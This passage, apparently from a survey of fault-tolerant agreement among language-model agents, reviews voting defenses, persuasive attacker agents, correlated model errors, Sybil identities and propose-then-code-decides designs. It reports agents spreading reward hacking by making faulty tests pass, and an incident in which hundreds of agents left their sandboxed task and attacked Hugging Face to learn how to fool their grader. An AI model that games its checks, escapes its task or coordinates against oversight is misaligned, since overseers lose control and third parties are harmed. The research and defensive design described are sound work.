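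### Honest agents can agree on a mistake

He and Yu call an agent "honest" if it follows the voting protocol, whether or not its judgment is right. In their main example, an operator requests write access for a read-only account. Several agents examine the same request and evidence, and a quorum approves it, although the change breaks a security boundary. Every signature is genuine and no agent has equivocated, so agreement holds.

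No rule based only on votes can guarantee that it will never accept an unsafe action. For any set of signed votes that the rule accepts, the agents could have cast the same votes when the action was unsafe, and the rule would have accepted it then too. A guarantee needs something more, such as a trusted test, independent evidence or a limit on how many honest agents endorse the same bad action.

Mistakes by honest agents also use up the margin that the classical bound reserves for attackers. Suppose three of ten agents are compromised and the quorum is seven. The attackers need only four mistaken approvals to push through a bad payment. If the attackers withhold their votes, one mistaken refusal blocks a good payment, because all seven honest agents must approve it. With only one compromised agent, the same quorum would withstand five mistaken approvals or two mistaken refusals.

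He and Yu therefore set separate limits for mistaken approvals and for honest votes that the group can't use, such as refusals, abstentions and late replies. A developer has to estimate these limits by testing the agents, and the estimates hold only for the models, prompts and kinds of task tested. An attacker who can choose the task may pick one on which the agents do unusually badly.

### Which assumptions code can enforce

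A language model can make different decisions when given identical inputs. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) queried models five times on each of about 750 strategic scenarios. GPT-5 made the same decision all five times in 61.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 92.7%. Replicas that each consult a model could therefore end up in different states even if they process the same requests in the same order. The remedy that Castro and Liskov use for clocks would also work here. The replicas would first agree on the model's output, and then all use that copy.

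*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* also reports that frontier models easily break public promises when doing so serves their interest. An agent's promise to follow a rule is therefore no substitute for code that enforces the rule.

Signatures are easy to add with ordinary code, but they can't show whether someone hijacked the agent before it signed. They also can't authenticate a vote that another agent reports in its own words, because the signature on the report belongs to the agent that wrote it. The code therefore has to pass on the original signed vote.

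Known message delays are harder to arrange. When Ruan and colleagues ran three commercial and open models on competition math problems, the fastest took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest 370.6 seconds. On easier problems, different models were slowest in different rounds, so a developer couldn't avoid the delay by leaving one out. With a conveniently short deadline, the system would treat many honest agents as crashed.

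This matters for the most generous classical bounds, which allow a majority of the agents to be compromised when delays are known. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that a Byzantine agreement protocol cannot tolerate half or more of its agents being compromised if it must also work when delays turn out to be unlimited, even if there are no attackers in that case. The only exceptions are protocols whose validity condition is so weak that they could always return the same preset value.

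Some designs go further and let no part of the guarantee depend on a model. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) keeps every language model outside the trusted part of the system. Models may submit proposals and evidence, but ordinary code certifies the evidence and decides whether a change can go ahead. The guarantee then depends on whether the code's tests cover what could go wrong.

The table lists what each assumption requires when the members are language model agents.

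| Assumption | Does it hold by itself? | What ordinary code can enforce | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents follow the protocol | No. Berdoz and colleagues' agents failed in most runs without attackers | Sending, relaying, counting, averaging and stopping | That the model's first vote or estimate is sensible |
| Honest agents can't be talked round | No. Some models change most of their answers after seeing another's | A recorded final vote that the agent can't change | That nobody misled the agent before it voted |
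| Honest agents can tell when two answers are equal | Only for numbers and fixed options | Votes on a fixed list or on one exact proposal | That differently worded answers mean the same thing |
| Messages are authenticated | Only where the system prevents forgery, as Berdoz and colleagues' simulator did | Signatures on every original message | That nobody hijacked the agent before it signed |
| Replies arrive within a known time | No. Average response times differed by a factor of up to 64 | Deadlines, after which a reply counts as missing | That a late agent is really faulty |
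| The agreed answer is true | No. Classical agreement never promised this | A fixed test of the answer, where one exists | Truth where nobody can write such a test |

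## Can a group survive a majority of bad agents when answers can be checked?

A classical protocol can only count votes, because agents can't tell from a vote to pay or refuse whether it is a good one. With a math problem, however, any agent that receives an answer can work through the problem and may notice that the answer is right. If one honest agent finds the right answer and the others recognize it, it might not matter how many wrong answers arrive with it. But agents don't always recognize a right answer, and in a team without defenses, one bad member can undo most of the benefit of working together.

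### One bad member in a team without defenses

Answers could not be checked in the reading test where one deceptive agent lowered the score of Wolf and colleagues' system by 48.5 points. Three agents wrote arguments about a multiple-choice question, three more read those arguments and wrote their own, and a final agent chose the answer. The final agent never saw the passage, and each of the other six saw only part of it. The honest agents knew the right answer and argued for it without stating it.

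Working alone, the final agent answered 37.9% of the questions correctly, and six honest advisers raised that to 92.8%. When one adviser (14% of the seven agents) argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%. Leaving out that adviser's message raised accuracy by about 45 percentage points, even though the final agent received no information about that adviser's part of the passage.

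The best defense sorted the last three advisers' messages into two groups by meaning and discarded the smaller group, which brought accuracy back to 82%. This only works if most of the three are honest, because with two liars it would tend to discard the honest message.

How much one faulty agent matters also depends on how the team is organized. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six teams running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Average scores fell by 23.7 points in teams where work passes down a line, by 10.5 points where agents discuss as equals, and by 5.5 points where a higher-level agent compares several versions. Structure may not explain the whole difference, because the faulty agent's share of the team ranged from 20% (one of five) to 50% (one of two).

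Writing code suffered most, losing 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Code is easier to check than a translation, but that helps only if someone checks it. Syntax errors barely affected one team that ran its code through a compiler, a program that rejects code with invalid syntax. Most teams had more trouble with valid code that did the wrong thing than with syntax errors. In one example, the agents noticed a bug but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

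Huang and colleagues then told each agent in a three-agent coding team to challenge the others' work, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected every message. The faulty coder had cut the team's success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and these two changes raised it to 75.0%. But the inspector has to be honest, because it can rewrite anything the other agents send.

A hostile agent can also defend its wrong answer in a debate. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had one of three agents (33%) argue for a wrong answer over three rounds, and the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 10 to almost 40 points. Part of this loss occurs because one vote in three is now always wrong, so the change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion. Between those rounds, groups running GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 points, while groups running GPT-4o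 ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.

Extending the debate to nine rounds did not help the honest agents recover. Larger groups, of up to six agents, scored higher overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the agents about a possible attacker helped only some models.

Newer experiments suggest that one capable honest agent can offset much of this damage. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) gave hard math problems to three honest agents running Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 42% accuracy after five rounds of debate. Replacing one of them with an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, raised the honest agents' accuracy to 71%. When the replacement was hostile, accuracy fell to 22%.

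They also tested a group with one hostile Llama agent among its three members (33%). On 30.8% of the problems that every honest agent had solved at the start, at least one honest agent later switched to a wrong answer. When an honest gpt-oss-120b agent replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, this fell to 6.1%. The gpt-oss-120b agent was probably better at math and was itself one of the two agents being measured, so the improvement may come as much from its skill as from its being a different model.

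### The claim that a group can survive six bad agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language model agents can withstand six bad agents out of seven (86%). Their method is confidence-weighted voting:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor's confidence is higher than its own.
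3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose six agents answer 60 with a confidence of 0.6, and one answers 45 with a confidence of 0.9. An ordinary majority vote would choose 60, but confidence-weighted voting chooses 45. The method can therefore tolerate any number of wrong agents as long as the right answer has the highest confidence.

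Zheng and colleagues obtained the scores either by asking each agent how confident it was or by using a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. They tested the agents on math problems and on a safety task that included harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The table gives the results for groups in which all seven agents could communicate directly.

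| Source of confidence | Task | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | Math | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Agent's own report | Safety | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Probe | Math | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe | Safety | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The six bad agents ran weaker models than the seventh, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, or Llama 3 alongside Llama 3.1. None was trying to deceive anyone, so they are better described as honest agents that make mistakes than as compromised ones. In the math test with self-reported confidence, an average of 4.9 of the seven agents were right at the start, so about four of the six supposedly bad agents already had the right answer.

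The probe tests were harder, since only one agent in seven was right at the start. But each task had only ten questions, which the experimenters had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. A score of 100% on those questions is weak evidence of how the method would do on others.

The probe also has to run inside each agent. That is reasonable when one company runs the whole group, but in a decentralized group, a hostile operator could report any score it liked.

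### Why the one-third bound still holds

The one-third bound applies to decisions that nobody can check and agents that may lie in any way. Zheng and colleagues tested agents that did not lie on questions with right answers, so their results don't contradict the bound.

Suppose eight of ten agents looking for the combination to a safe are compromised. One of the two honest agents finds it and sends it to the other. The eight attackers send wrong combinations, contradict themselves and claim to be certain. The second honest agent tries all nine combinations it received, and one of them opens the safe. The attackers can win only by blocking the honest agent's message or by sending more combinations than the receiver has time to try.

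Now suppose the ten agents are choosing a meeting time. The honest agent receives nine proposals but has no way to test them, and the eight from attackers look as good as the one from the other honest agent. It can only count them, so the classical bounds apply.

Agents that can check answers can also end up divided when more than one answer is right. If the agents need a program that passes a set of tests, an attacker can write two different programs that both pass, then send one to half of the honest agents and the other to the rest. Every honest agent ends up with a working program, but the group has not agreed on one. The agents can't use tests to choose between the two programs, so they again need a classical protocol.

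### One agent that claims to be certain

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests confidence-weighted voting against an agent that always reports a confidence of 1. The alternative is the paper's own filter, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which the receiving agents do the scoring. The agents first answer the question and score their own answers. They then repeat these steps, six times in the experiments:

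1. **Exchange.** Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbors.
2. **Score.** Each agent's model solves the problem independently, compares the result with each answer it received, and scores that answer from 0 to 1.
3. **Filter.** The agent looks at the answers that scored lower than its own and discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of bad neighbors it must tolerate.
4. **Refine.** The model sees its own answer and the remaining ones with their scores. Its instructions are to prefer answers with high scores but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

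For example, suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8. Its six neighbors' answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent discards the three lowest-scoring answers and reconsiders its own using the other three. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

The main test on commonsense questions used four agents running GPT-5, two running the weaker GPT-4o, and one hostile agent (14% of the group) that claimed full confidence. All seven could communicate directly with one another. Average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with the older method, confidence-weighted voting, but stayed at 69.5% with the newer Self-Anchored Consensus. These averages count the hostile agent as always wrong. Among the six honest agents alone, accuracy fell from about 81% to 17% with confidence-weighted voting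 and stayed at 81% with Self-Anchored Consensus.

The test had only 30 questions, but larger tests showed a similar pattern. On 500 math problems, again with one hostile agent among seven, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%. Confidence-weighted voting cut the stronger agents' accuracy from 68% to 47%.

In another test, three hostile agents (43% of the group) joined four honest ones running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. Before exchanging any messages, each honest agent solved every problem in a set from a math competition. After the exchange, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 10% with confidence-weighted voting and 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus, so even with Self-Anchored Consensus they would have done slightly better by ignoring the group.

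### What the proofs leave open

Self-Anchored Consensus requires a network that is (F + 1)-robust, which is a condition on how well its parts are connected. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbors, so the filter always leaves at least one answer. No network of seven agents is more than 4-robust, which limits F to 3. If all seven agents are neighbors, the method is designed for at most three bad agents (43%), which is less than a majority.

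The paper proves two properties for such a network, provided that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbors. "Bad" neighbors include honest agents that are currently wrong. The first property is that every answer a reliable agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. If the agent gives its own answer only 0.1, it discards only answers that score below 0.1, so most hostile answers get through.

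The second property is that after every agent has filtered its neighbors, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through relays. But that agent may be hostile, and both properties can hold even when an honest agent hears only from hostile ones. Suppose three of seven agents are hostile, and an honest agent mistakenly gives its three honest neighbors the lowest scores. If those scores are also below its own, it discards all three, leaving only the hostile agents.

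The proofs therefore don't guarantee that any agent ends up with the right answer, or that honest agents end up with the same answer. Both outcomes depend on how well the models score answers and revise their own. To judge an answer to a math problem, the model first solves the problem itself, so an agent that can't solve it may not recognize the right answer.

### A more persuasive attacker

The hostile agents in these tests were easy to catch because they sent answers to unrelated questions. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which one of four debating agents (25%) was an attacker trained to persuade the other three. The agents answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy with different defenses, including a version of the trimming filter.

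| Defense | No attack | With one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Confidence-weighted voting | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Trimming filter | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Training the honest agents to resist | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Self-Anchored Consensus recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. An agent's own judgment is a weak defense against an attacker that has learned how to influence it. A separate language model that read the debates correctly identified the attacker in only 13% of them.

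The most effective defense was training the honest agents on examples of attacks, so that they kept the answers they would have given without an attacker. This training also worked against another team's persuasive attacker, which the agents had not seen in training. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain their own attacker to get around the defense, as a real attacker might.

Another test used a game with no right answer, in which agents started at random positions on a line and had to meet at one point. Without an attacker, the honest agents met in 45.8% of games. Adding Self-Anchored Consensus cut this to 25.1%. No position is more correct than another, so the scores could not measure correctness, and discarding messages probably made it harder for the agents to coordinate.

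With the attacker present, the honest agents met in 14.0% of games without a defense, 13.7% with Self-Anchored Consensus, and 13.8% with confidence-weighted voting. When every agent was honest, confidence-weighted voting raised the rate to 71.5%.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Even a checker that is nearly always right can accept a wrong answer when it has many to judge. Suppose six compromised agents each send a different wrong answer, and the checker accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of rejecting all six and about a 26% chance of accepting at least one.

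The honest agent's right answer may also pass. If it always does, and the group picks at random among the passing answers, the group chooses a wrong one about 14% of the time.

The next table gives the chance that at least one wrong answer passes. The last column uses an error rate of 16%, roughly that of a probe from Zheng and colleagues that correctly judged 84.3% of math answers. Their method compares confidence scores instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so the column doesn't predict how well their method would perform.

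| Different wrong answers | Checker accepts 1% of them | 5% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |
| 99 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk from six wrong answers below 1%, the checker could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 600. If the same six agents can each send a new answer in ten rounds, the checker has to reject 60 wrong answers. With a 5% chance of accepting each one, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. Limiting how many answers each agent may submit reduces this risk.

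An attacker that can run the checker privately doesn't need many agents. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the attacker would have to try about 20 on average to find one that passes, and a single compromised agent could then submit it. The checker's mistakes may also not be independent, especially if it runs on the same model that wrote the answers.

### Which answers can be checked

| Task | How an agent can check an answer | What can still go wrong |
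|---|---|---|
| Finding a combination or the factors of a number | Try the combination or multiply the factors | Very little |
| Writing a formal proof | Run a proof-checking program | The proof may be of the wrong statement |
| Writing code | Run it on a set of tests | The tests may miss a fault |
| Solving a math word problem | Solve it again and compare | The checking agent may not be able to solve it |
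| Answering a question about a document | Read the document | The checking agent may not have access to it |
| Translating or judging a text | Ask for another opinion | There may be no fixed standard |
| Forecasting a price | Wait for the real price | The group must decide before then |
| Choosing a meeting time or a shared name | No check is possible | There is no right answer |

Sometimes only one of two possible answers can be checked. If a group is reviewing a program for security flaws, one honest agent can prove that a flaw exists by giving an input that triggers it. Every other agent can run that input, however many compromised members insist that the program is safe. But if nobody reports a flaw, the group can't tell whether the program is safe or the honest agents missed something. The group can therefore let any single agent block the program with reproducible evidence, but it shouldn't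 let a single agent approve it.

Many decisions can be only partly checked. If an invoice doesn't match its signed purchase order, an honest payment agent can refuse to pay, even if the other nine agents are compromised and vote to approve. But no such check can show whether the firms should pay now or wait for a disputed delivery. The agents still have to vote on that, and the classical limits on compromised agents apply.

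## What if the agents share a weakness, or one attacker runs many of them?

The classical guarantees all depend on the developer's assumption that the number of compromised agents will stay within a limit. For example, Castro and Liskov's protocol keeps ten replicas consistent as long as at most three (30%) are compromised, but nothing in it stops an attacker from compromising a fourth. The assumption is much safer when agents fail independently than when one cause can affect them all.

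### Ten agents with the same flaw

Suppose the ten payment agents use a protocol that tolerates three compromised members, and each agent has a 5% chance of becoming compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that four or more agents become compromised that year is about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten agents run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a flaw in it that lets them hijack all ten at once. Each agent's own risk is still 5%, but the group also has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, about fifty times the chance when agents are compromised independently.

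The table adds a case in between, where one percentage point of each agent's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent.

| Source of each agent's 5% risk | 10 agents exceed a limit of 3 | 100 agents exceed a limit of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes only | 0.1% | Less than one in a billion billion |
| Mostly independent, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One shared flaw | 5% | 5% |

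Adding agents makes a group far safer if they fail independently, but it doesn't protect against a flaw they all share. Testing also couldn't confirm a failure probability as low as one in a billion billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently.

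### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

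Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that independent failures would have produced. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

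Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the next million tests given to the 48 programs that passed the first 200, two or more programs failed on 429, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same error, again in geometry. Voting still helped, since groups of three failed on an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for single programs. The published averages suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Any group of three with at least two of those 18 would fail on all 419.

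Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, though, so they don't necessarily make more of the same mistakes overall.

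When agents make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models on legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote scored only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

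Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth less than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would have been expected from independent errors. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and people themselves disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings.

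For a group with a fixed limit on faulty agents, the average correlation between pairs matters less than how often many agents fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the 67 models in a large test all failed on 5.2% of the math problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would raise it just as shared mistakes would.

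Shared mistakes also help attackers. With three of the ten payment agents compromised and a quorum of seven, a forged invoice goes through if four honest agents approve it by mistake. If each of the seven honest agents approves 10% of forgeries and their mistakes are independent, about 0.3% of forgeries go through. If they all miss the same forgeries, 10% go through.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes. They did not test whether an attack that hijacks one model also hijacks another. Such shared hijacking could be more or less common than shared wrong answers.

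### Cheating that spreads during a run

Even if few agents are compromised at the start, the number can grow. A proof that allows three compromised agents usually means three in total over the whole run, so it gives no protection if one compromised agent takes over three others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code that singled out particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

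In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The software usually labeled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. The table shows results from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
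| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A developer who tested these agents one at a time would badly underestimate the risk. If ten agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, more than three would cheat in only about 0.4% of runs. But nearly all of them would cheat once they had all seen a cheat get accepted.

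Agents also cheated without a planted example. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents where each agent saw the latest work of six neighbors. One planted agent (0.4%) always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. By then about 58 of the 256 agents (23%) were cheating, including the planted one.

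The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating, because only six agents could see its code and about 21 (11% of the free agents) cheated. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since no agent cheated when the networks worked on a second problem.

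Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and two after two warnings. But when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The choice of model made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for related models or other settings, because in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

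Harmful instructions can spread in a similar way if a hijacked agent's messages hijack the agents that read them. Like a stray letter in the naming game, the instructions die out if each hijacked agent hijacks fewer than one other on average. If each hijacks two, one hijacked agent becomes three after one step and seven after two, which is more than a group of ten can tolerate.

### Seven hundred agents and no outside attacker

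In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there over several days.

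The agents' main goal was to fool the program they believed would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how that program worked. When one agent found a way in, the others quickly joined. The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the grading program or information about it, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task.

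About 700 agents took part in the attack. They were at most 7% of all the agents OpenAI had launched, well below one third, but about 58% of those that used the message board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

None of these percentages describes the danger well. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and similar reasons to cheat, so when one agent found the attack useful, the others usually did too. An honest majority had no fixed group of hostile agents to outvote. Any agent could also act against Hugging Face without the others' consent, so a protocol that protected the group's decisions would not have protected Hugging Face.

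OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The overall findings are based on about 1,300 transcripts and the messages themselves, but the counts of motives are less certain.

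### One attacker with many names

Some agents on the message board began signing their messages so that others could tell who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys belong to different agents.

Protocols count identities, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) points out that a single participant with many identities can control a large share of a system. Suppose an attacker runs one of the ten payment agents, and anyone may join the group. Without hijacking any other agent, the attacker can register four more and control five of 14 (36%), which is more than any protocol with unsigned messages can tolerate. If it registers ten instead, it controls 11 of 20 (55%) and can win a majority vote.

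An attacker needs half as many identities as there are honest agents to reach one third of the total. If new identities are free, a guarantee against "up to a third of all agents" therefore offers no protection. Fake identities can also overturn a convention, even if the honest agents count each supporter only once.

Douceur shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have similar resources. A group could require every agent to solve a hard puzzle, and all of them would have to do so at the same time, or one computer could solve the puzzles one after another and pass for many agents. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary member could still pass for a hundred members. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*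 finds that tests of this kind are the most common proposal, but that no general solution exists.

### What it takes to keep fake agents out

A group can restrict who joins, for example by requiring each new agent to have sponsors among the existing members. If at most three members are compromised, requiring four sponsors ensures that at least one is honest. That honest sponsor could still be fooled, and the rule also keeps out honest newcomers who don't know anyone in the group.

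Another approach is to weight votes by stake, meaning money that each member deposits. The limit on f then becomes a limit on the attacker's share of the money, and splitting a deposit among ten identities gives the attacker no extra votes. If the honest members have deposited $900,000, the attacker needs to deposit $450,000 to hold a third of the total.

Stake ties up money that members could use elsewhere and gives the richest members the most influence. The group can confiscate the deposit of an agent that signs two contradictory messages, because anyone can check the proof. Punishing an agent for approving a bad invoice is much harder, because the approval might have been an honest mistake. An attacker may also accept losing its deposit if it can steal more than the deposit is worth. And if it hijacks someone else's agent, it gets that agent's voting power without paying for it.

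Finally, the group can have someone verify who operates each agent and give each operator one vote. Under that rule, OpenAI's 1,200 agents would have had one vote in total. But whoever does the verifying becomes a central authority, which can make mistakes, refuse honest applicants or come under attack. Checking identities also takes time and reduces privacy, and one owner may still control several companies that look independent. Nor does verification prevent ten unrelated firms from running the same model, in which case a single flaw could compromise all ten agents.

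## Which protocol designs raise the number of compromised agents a system can survive?

Suppose three more firms join the ten in the payment example, and someone has verified that all 13 agents have different operators. With unsigned messages, a classical protocol then tolerates four compromised agents (31%) and uses a quorum of nine. The group can lose this guarantee if language models run the protocol themselves, and it can sometimes tolerate more compromised agents by restricting what they can do. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent groups, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that any such percentage is incomplete without rules on who may join and how the group identifies its members.

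### Let agents propose and let code decide

The first change is to take the counting away from the models. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a design from Meta, split one agent's work among separate programs that communicate through a shared log:

1. The model writes the action it intends to take in the log.
2. Voters read the entry and add their votes. A voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
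3. An ordinary program called the decider counts the votes and records whether the action may go ahead.
4. Another program carries out the approved actions and no others.

This design was tested with a 2024 model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent. Without a defense, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A rule-based voter stopped every unwanted action, and the 1.4% of attacks that still succeeded required no action. But the voter also blocked useful work. Adding a language model as a second voter recovered most of that work, so the agent completed only 3% fewer ordinary tasks than without a defense. With both voters, tasks took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens.

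The same split works for a group of agents. In an example from *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026), two agents notice a full disk. One proposes deleting a temporary directory, and the other proposes clearing a cache. Both actions may be safe, but the replicas stay identical only if the group votes on one exact proposal.

If each firm runs its own copy of the counting code on the same signed votes, the group of 13 payment agents tolerates four compromised agents, whatever messages the models exchange. Anand and Pappas's trimming filter gives only part of this protection, because the model still chooses the number it sends.

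A flawed rule for counting votes can let a few compromised agents change the result. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flaw in its own protocol, which judges whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favor of "insufficient evidence", and two compromised agents vote "support", tying the vote at five each. The published protocol broke ties in favor of "support" and accepted five signatures as a quorum, so it would certify the view of a minority of the honest agents. A four-line fix now requires a winning margin of at least one vote.

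Counting votes correctly also doesn't improve the quality of what the agents approve. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the rules the voters enforce, which may differ from the rules the owner intended. The worst mistake would be to approve an action that replaces the voters, so Balakrishnan and colleagues run the voters on machines that the executing program can't reach.

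### Stop agents from supporting both sides

The one-third bound is so low partly because a compromised agent can approve two conflicting decisions. Suppose the 13 firms' shared account has enough money for only one of two invoices, and at most four agents are compromised. With a quorum of nine, any two quorums share at least five agents, so at least one honest agent would have to approve both invoices for both to pass.

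With a quorum of seven, two quorums may share only one agent. If that agent is compromised, both invoices can go through. But if no agent could approve both, one shared agent would be enough to prevent the conflict. The group could then use a quorum of seven and tolerate six compromised agents (46%). In general, preventing equivocation can lower the required group size from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

Signatures alone don't achieve this when message delays are unknown, because the honest agents may discover the conflicting signatures too late. *Recipe* (2025) cites a 2012 proof by Clement and colleagues that a reliable broadcast with 2f + 1 members must prevent equivocation and let an agent that forwards a message prove who wrote it. Digital signatures provide that proof of authorship, but *uBFT* (2022) notes that message authentication codes, a faster alternative based on secret keys shared by two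 agents, do not.

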